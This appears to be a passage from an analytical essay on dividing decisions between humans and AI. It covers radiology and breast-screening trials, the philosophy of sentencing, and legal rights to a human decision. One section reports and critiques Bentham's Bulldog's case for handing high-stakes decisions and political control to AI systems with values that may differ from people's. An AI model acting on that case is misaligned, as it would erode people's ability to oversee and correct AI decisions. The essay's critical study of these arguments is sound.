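Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two errors in combining the evidence. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which alone would only have reduced the benefit of having it. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. This double counting, which Amin and colleagues later modelled, can make a person worse off with advice than without it.

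The team then worked out who should read which X-rays, taking into account the cost of a radiologist's time. In most cases, the best plan was to leave the decision either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see the AI's prediction. If the radiologists had combined the evidence properly, the best plan would have assigned many more cases to the two together. The study therefore supports using both AI and radiologists, but mostly by assigning each patient to one or the other instead of having them share the diagnosis.

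There were no certain diagnoses to check against, so "accurate" here means agreeing with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. The panel could make the same mistakes as the participants, although other ways of setting the reference answers gave similar results. The AI was an older image classifier. A newer system that could read the clinical history would take away the radiologists' main advantage, and researchers would have to work out again how best to divide cases between radiologists and the AI.

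### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested a shared arrangement by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system estimated the risk of cancer, sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

The AI arrangement cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial's main results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, concern interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one. There were 82 among the 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among the 52,872 in the standard group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). So the trial showed that the AI arrangement was not appreciably worse, but did not establish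 that it prevents interval cancers.

Screening caught 338 of the AI group's 420 cancers (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the standard group. False alarms were about equally common in the two groups. Some of the extra cancers caught in the AI group may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, which longer follow-up might reveal.

MASAI is good evidence that people with AI can do as well as people alone, with far less work. It does not show whether they do better than AI alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram. The published comparisons also do not show how often radiologists corrected the AI's mistakes. If a later system became much more accurate, a hospital could not cite MASAI to support either dropping or keeping the remaining radiologist.

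### Why a better machine needs a new trial

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Ferrario, Facchini and Durán point out that researchers can measure complementarity only afterwards, once they know the right answers. A good result describes a particular group of people using a particular system on past cases. Little is known about how long it lasts when the system changes or people change how they use it. Ferrario and colleagues would treat past complementarity as one piece of evidence that an arrangement is reliable, along with others such as its stability after an update.

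The figures from the AI safety study show how quickly the position could change. Without help, people correctly answered 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, and missed 23.7% of those it got right. Suppose a new model is right 95% of the time and people's two rates stay the same.

| | Sonnet (65.3% right) | New model (95% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that people could correct | 12.7% of questions | 1.8% |
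| Correct answers that people could spoil | 15.5% of questions | 22.5% |
| Chances to spoil for each chance to correct | 1.2 | 12 |

With Sonnet, a sorter could gain from any signal that was slightly more common where people were right than where the model was right. With the new model, the signal would have to be more than 12 times as common, and no method in either 2026 study came close. But people's two rates would probably change with the new model. Its remaining mistakes might be too subtle for anyone to spot, or so odd that anyone could spot them, and only a trial with that model would show which.

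The table also gives every mistake equal weight. Suppose its percentages apply to plans where wrongly stopping a safe one wastes an hour and letting an unsafe one through leads to 20 hours of repairs. For every 1,000 plans, following people's judgement instead of the new model's would waste about 225 hours but save about 360 hours of repairs. People would then be worth keeping as a check, even though the model was right far more often.

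## Decisions with no agreed measure of success

Researchers could score the trials of shared decisions because they had the right answers, or at least an expert panel's opinion of them. A judge who sends a burglar to prison for three years never gets such an answer. Records can later show whether the burglar committed another crime, but not whether three years was the right sentence. The same is true when a health minister chooses between more hip operations and more psychiatric nurses, or when anyone asks how much the suffering of wild animals matters.

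### Someone has to say what "better" means

The best reply to the objection that the view undermines itself was that people can score decisions they would make badly themselves. For example, a clerk who cannot predict crime can still count convictions. But in sentencing, whether the machine or the judges score better may depend on what people choose to count.

Suppose a machine sentences 1,000 burglars and a group of judges sentences 1,000 similar ones. After release, 300 of the machine's burglars reoffend, compared with 340 of the judges'. But a panel of citizens thinks the machine's sentences are too long or too short by 10 months on average, and the judges' by only 4. Using the machine means 40 fewer reoffenders, at a cost of

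1,000 × (10 − 4) = 6,000 months

of extra undeserved punishment or leniency. That is 150 months for each person who doesn't reoffend. Someone who thinks the price is worth paying will say the machine sentences better, and someone who doesn't will prefer the judges. Another 100,000 cases would make the figures more precise without settling the disagreement.

The lack of an agreed measure strengthens the objection that the view undermines itself. If people are too bad at weighing safety against fairness to sentence offenders, they are also too bad at it to judge that the machine's sentences are better. A defender can answer that a legislature should set the goal and the machine should apply it. That is coherent, but people would still have to make the hardest judgement.

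### Asking an AI what is valuable

Bentham's Bulldog, who wants AI systems to make most high-stakes decisions eventually, would not leave that judgement with people for good. The handoff essay's alternative has roughly four steps:

1. Developers build AI systems that want to find moral truths and will change their minds for good reasons.
2. People establish that the systems are good at philosophy. They could survey professional philosophers about this and design benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.
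3. People ask the systems whether anything is objectively valuable and, if so, what.
4. If something is, the systems pursue it. If nothing is, they pursue a reasonable compromise among human values.

Reflection might lead the systems to strange values that are neither true nor what anyone wants. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a system able to discover moral truths could also tell whether there are any. The argument then depends on the second step, testing whether the systems are good at philosophy.

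Some philosophical skills are easy enough to test. A benchmark could ask whether an argument is valid or whether a theory contradicts itself. But these skills do not show which of two consistent theories is true. Bentham's Bulldog gives an example from population ethics, which asks how good it is to bring more people into existence. *Totalism* ranks populations by their total welfare. A *critical-level* view counts an extra life as good only if its welfare is above a certain level. Take a million people with a welfare of 50 each, and 100 million people with a welfare of 1 each, and set the critical level at 5:

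| | One million people at 50 | 100 million people at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 50 million | 100 million |
| Critical-level view | (50 − 5) × 1 million = 45 million | (1 − 5) × 100 million = −400 million |

Totalism ranks the larger population higher, while the critical-level view ranks it below having nobody at all. The arithmetic is correct in both rows. The designers of a benchmark could mark one of the rankings wrong only if they had already decided which theory was right.

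The survey has a similar problem. Philosophers can recognise a careful or original argument, but they disagree about many of the conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog also wants the systems to hold some moral views that people don't hold, and the philosophers would have no independent way to tell whether such a view was a discovery or a mistake. Developers could train a system only on texts written before 1700 and see whether it concludes that slavery is wrong. Success would be impressive, but the examiners would be judging it by today's morality, which Bentham's Bulldog suspects is badly mistaken in other ways.

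The fourth step also depends on human judgement. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that, if there are no moral facts, the systems should decide as a parliament of moral theories would, with seats allocated according to what people would believe after ideal reflection. Someone must define ideal reflection and choose how the parliament makes decisions. In the essay's example, totalists hold 50% of the seats and two other groups share the rest. If totalists held 51%, they would win every vote under majority rule, but would control only 51% of the resources if the parliament divided resources in proportion to seats.

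Bentham's Bulldog accepts that ethics is harder to verify than many other subjects, but thinks there is a decent chance of eventually building systems that can solve it. Even if that fails, Bentham's Bulldog expects that just an improved version of Claude would make better high-stakes decisions than people do. That may be true, but it depends on somebody's view of which decisions are better.

### Successors with different values

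Even if the tests worked, people might not want to hand power to systems that disagree with them about morality. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already accept something similar. Future generations will probably reject some of today's values, yet most people would oppose locking today's values in. A chief executive may hand over to a more technically able successor with somewhat different values. People also rely on experts without sharing all their values, and few would insist that people who know nothing about cancer vote on which treatments to develop.

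These examples show that people can reasonably give power to someone who doesn't share all their values. But most of them include a safeguard or an agreed goal. A board can look at the company's accounts and dismiss the new chief executive. Cancer researchers and patients mostly agree that the treatment should cure the cancer.

Future generations are a closer comparison, since nobody alive today will be able to dismiss them. But people accept that future generations will be in charge at least partly because they will be living in the world and have a claim to run it, not because they have shown that they are better at ethics.

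Bentham's Bulldog makes a related argument for AI. If there are eventually huge numbers of conscious AI systems, giving them political rights would hand them control, because they would outnumber humans. This argument avoids the charge of undermining itself because it doesn't require showing that the systems judge better, but it does require evidence that they are conscious or have interests that matter morally. It also supports giving them votes, which is different from treating their verdicts as correct.

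### Awful humans and better teams

The false-dilemma objection also changes when a decision has no right answer, because people may then deserve a role for reasons other than accuracy. When there is a right answer, a person who shares the decision with a machine should correct more mistakes than they cause, or at least more serious ones.

*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) criticises two common arguments for using machines to make decisions about people. The "Awful Human Argument" is that people decide badly and machines can do better. The "Better Together Argument" is that people decide better with a machine's help than alone.

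Their main objection to the Awful Human Argument is that machines change what the decision is about by giving more weight to whatever is easy to measure. A law school might use an algorithm to find applicants who will pass the bar exam and get well-paid jobs. The algorithm could do this perfectly and still overlook a future journalist or someone who would take poorly paid work in the public interest. In sentencing, an algorithm can estimate the risk of reoffending but can't determine how much that risk should matter. The risk also depends partly on the sentence, since education in prison and the company of other prisoners can change what someone does after release.

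Solove and Matsumi also defend some human inconsistency. A biased judge affects a limited number of cases, and perhaps not all of them in the same way, while a biased algorithm can repeat its bias everywhere it is used. This is a good reason to worry about using one algorithm across a whole country, but it doesn't help a defendant who is assigned a harsh judge when another judge in the same courthouse is lenient.

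Solove and Matsumi object to the Better Together Argument on the grounds that people often trust algorithms too much and depart from them in the wrong cases. They cite an experiment with COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The warnings that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires about the tool's limitations had no significant effect on participants' decisions. They also report the scholar Ben Green's point that algorithms offer consistency while people offer discretion. Policymakers who ask for both often fail to say which should take priority when the two conflict.

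The essay's claim that machines cannot make moral or value judgements has dated, since current models can at least write competent moral arguments. The objection about goals still holds, because a model's ability to argue for several theories of punishment does not settle which one a court should use. But Solove and Matsumi offer no general plan for dividing decisions between people and machines, and say that nobody has a good one yet.

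### A right to a human decision, or to a better one

Some laws already give people a claim to a human decision-maker. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these significantly affect them. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. Louisiana lets a score rule out parole by itself.

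*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines four possible grounds for such a right. People might decide more accurately than machines. Those affected might have an interest in taking part and giving their reasons. Machines might fail to treat people as individuals or to give reasoned judgements. Finally, using machines might harm society. Huq concludes that none of these justifies a general right to a human decision. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one that also respects due process, privacy and equality.

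He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when a conscientious person looked into it. The law professor Cary Coglianese, who defends Huq's view in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), would rather fix the machine, although the case seems to support human review strongly. Human review can also have drawbacks. Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective tool for finding defective water pipes after community pressure, and people then found defective pipes at a much lower rate.

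Appeals to a human can increase the number of mistakes. An essay in Psyche describes a hypothetical case in which most complaints about school grades come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. Suppose a system gives 950 of 1,000 pupils the right grade. Ten pupils with unfairly low grades appeal, and so do 60 whose low grades are correct. If examiners raise the grades of eight of the ten and 15 of the 60, the number of wrong grades rises from 50 to 57.

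People might still want a human decision because it seems more respectful. Huq thinks a machine's decision may often be more respectful, because in an overloaded court or welfare office a powerful stranger may judge someone in a few minutes, perhaps out of dislike, while a machine is at least impersonal. Coglianese adds that eBay customers who have used its automated tool for settling disputes are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. This shows that people can be happy with an automated process, but they have much less to lose in a dispute over a parcel than in a case that could send them to prison.

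The reply that people have a right to a better decision, whoever makes it, works well for Taylor, because the flag on her file was simply wrong. It is much less help to the burglar until someone has said what makes one sentence better than another. Huq accepts a similar limit, saying that machines should not make ethical or morally charged judgements. He would still allow them to make predictions for use in sentencing, so the court would have to keep the prediction separate from the decision about what the offender deserves.

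### When nobody takes responsibility for a correct decision

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Susienka (2026) argues that people can lose something important even when an AI system reaches the same conclusion as human experts. The article focuses on relationships that already carry duties, such as those between judge and defendant or doctor and patient.

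According to Susienka, a judge owes a defendant "recognition respect", Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply as moral agents. When the stakes are high, this requires someone to understand what the decision means for the defendant's life and to take responsibility for it. An AI system cannot do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. A judge who merely reads out the system's verdict doesn't do it either, so even if the sentence is right, nobody has taken moral responsibility for it.

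Susienka thinks the people who hand over these decisions lose something too. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to a particular person may begin to ask whether the law is right. If citizens leave such questions to machines, they may stop feeling responsible for how their society treats people.

This defence of a human role does not depend on whether people improve accuracy, so the trials of shared decisions cannot refute it. It also requires more than a human's formal approval. Susienka doubts that officials who could override an AI system would do so often, and worries that they would mainly serve to take the blame when something went wrong. A machine could still give the judge information, but it could not make the final decision on the sentence.

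A right to a human decision is harder to defend when the human would be less accurate. If judges convicted more innocent people than a machine did, an innocent defendant might reasonably choose the machine. Susienka would let people have an AI judge if they wanted one, for example because their country's courts had a history of bias. Susienka therefore defends a right that applies in some high-stakes cases and that people can waive, and leaves the exact cases to public debate. The right is easier to defend in sentencing than in deciding guilt, because without an agreed right sentence, nobody can show that the human judge's is less accurate.

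### Judges who are unsure what they ought to do

Another argument for human judges is that they can explain their decisions, while many AI systems are too complicated for anyone to understand. Cox (2026) argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that this advantage often disappears in hard cases. Hercules is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge.

People who want an explanation usually want the reasons that produced the decision to match the reasons that are supposed to justify it. Cox says even an honest, sensible judge may be unable to give such an explanation because of *normative uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do. This uncertainty can remain even when all the facts are known.

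In Cox's example, a driverless car is heading for a crowded junction. A bystander named Turner hacks it and makes it swerve, which saves the crowd but injures a cyclist named Primo, who sues. On one legal theory, Turner must pay, because the law does not let people use someone's body as a mere means of saving others. On another, acting to protect the public is a complete defence. The judge thinks the two theories are equally likely to be correct, and under each, ruling the other way would be an obvious and serious mistake. The judge can therefore rationally flip a coin. The coin favours Turner, and the judge has to decide whether to disclose the coin flip in the written opinion.

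| Ruling | If the first theory is correct | If the second theory is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Primo wins | Right | Obviously wrong |
| Turner wins, because the defence is complete | Obviously wrong | Right |
| Turner wins, because of a coin | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

The case has a clear answer under both theories, so an opinion that mentions the coin is wrong under either one. The judge should give the legal reasons and leave out the coin, even though the coin settled the case. Cox says the same thing can happen with more ordinary methods, such as breaking the tie by asking which party can better afford the loss.

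If this is right, critics cannot reject a machine merely because its stated reasons might differ from the ones that produced its verdict. But the judge knows about the coin and could admit to it under questioning, while perhaps nobody knows what produced the machine's verdict. Some people will also think judges owe the public the truth about how they decided, even if it makes the opinion worse. Cox acknowledges that judges sometimes admit their uncertainty, and that doing so has drawbacks.

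### Building in a single theory

Cox uses the same uncertainty to argue against the reply that people are entitled only to a better decision. If nobody is sure what "better" means, the developers of an AI judge might pick the most plausible legal theory and build it in. Cox says this can go wrong in two ways.

Suppose one theory is 51% likely to be correct and allows either side to win, while another is 49% likely and allows only the plaintiff to win. Ruling for the plaintiff is acceptable under both theories, but a machine that follows only the more likely theory might rule for the defendant.

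The machine would also ignore how serious a mistake could be. Suppose a theory that is 90% likely says that ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake, while one that is 10% likely says that ruling for the defendant would be a huge one. If a minor mistake costs 1 and a huge one costs 100, the expected costs are

0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the plaintiff, and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for the defendant.

Ruling for the plaintiff is safer, even though the theory that favours the defendant is nine times as likely to be correct. This calculation assumes that both theories measure mistakes on the same scale. Cox points out that they often don't, and that nobody has a general solution.

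The objection applies to any judge, human or machine, who follows one favourite theory and ignores the rest. A machine could instead divide its confidence among several theories, as in the parliament of moral theories. Cox also describes research on AI systems that remain uncertain about what people want, act cautiously and ask questions.

Cox therefore thinks people should ask how much to decide at once, rather than whether humans or machines decide better. Drivers do well to decide in advance not to swerve for squirrels, because they have no time to think about it on the road. The rule works badly for kangaroos, but these may be rare enough that a car with a fixed rule is still safer overall. Courts usually have more time, and part of their job is to face hard cases. People may also learn from a new case that they were less sure of a principle than they thought, which is a reason to settle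 less in advance. A machine that stops to ask people about such a case does not have final authority over it, though it could still have that authority over routine cases.
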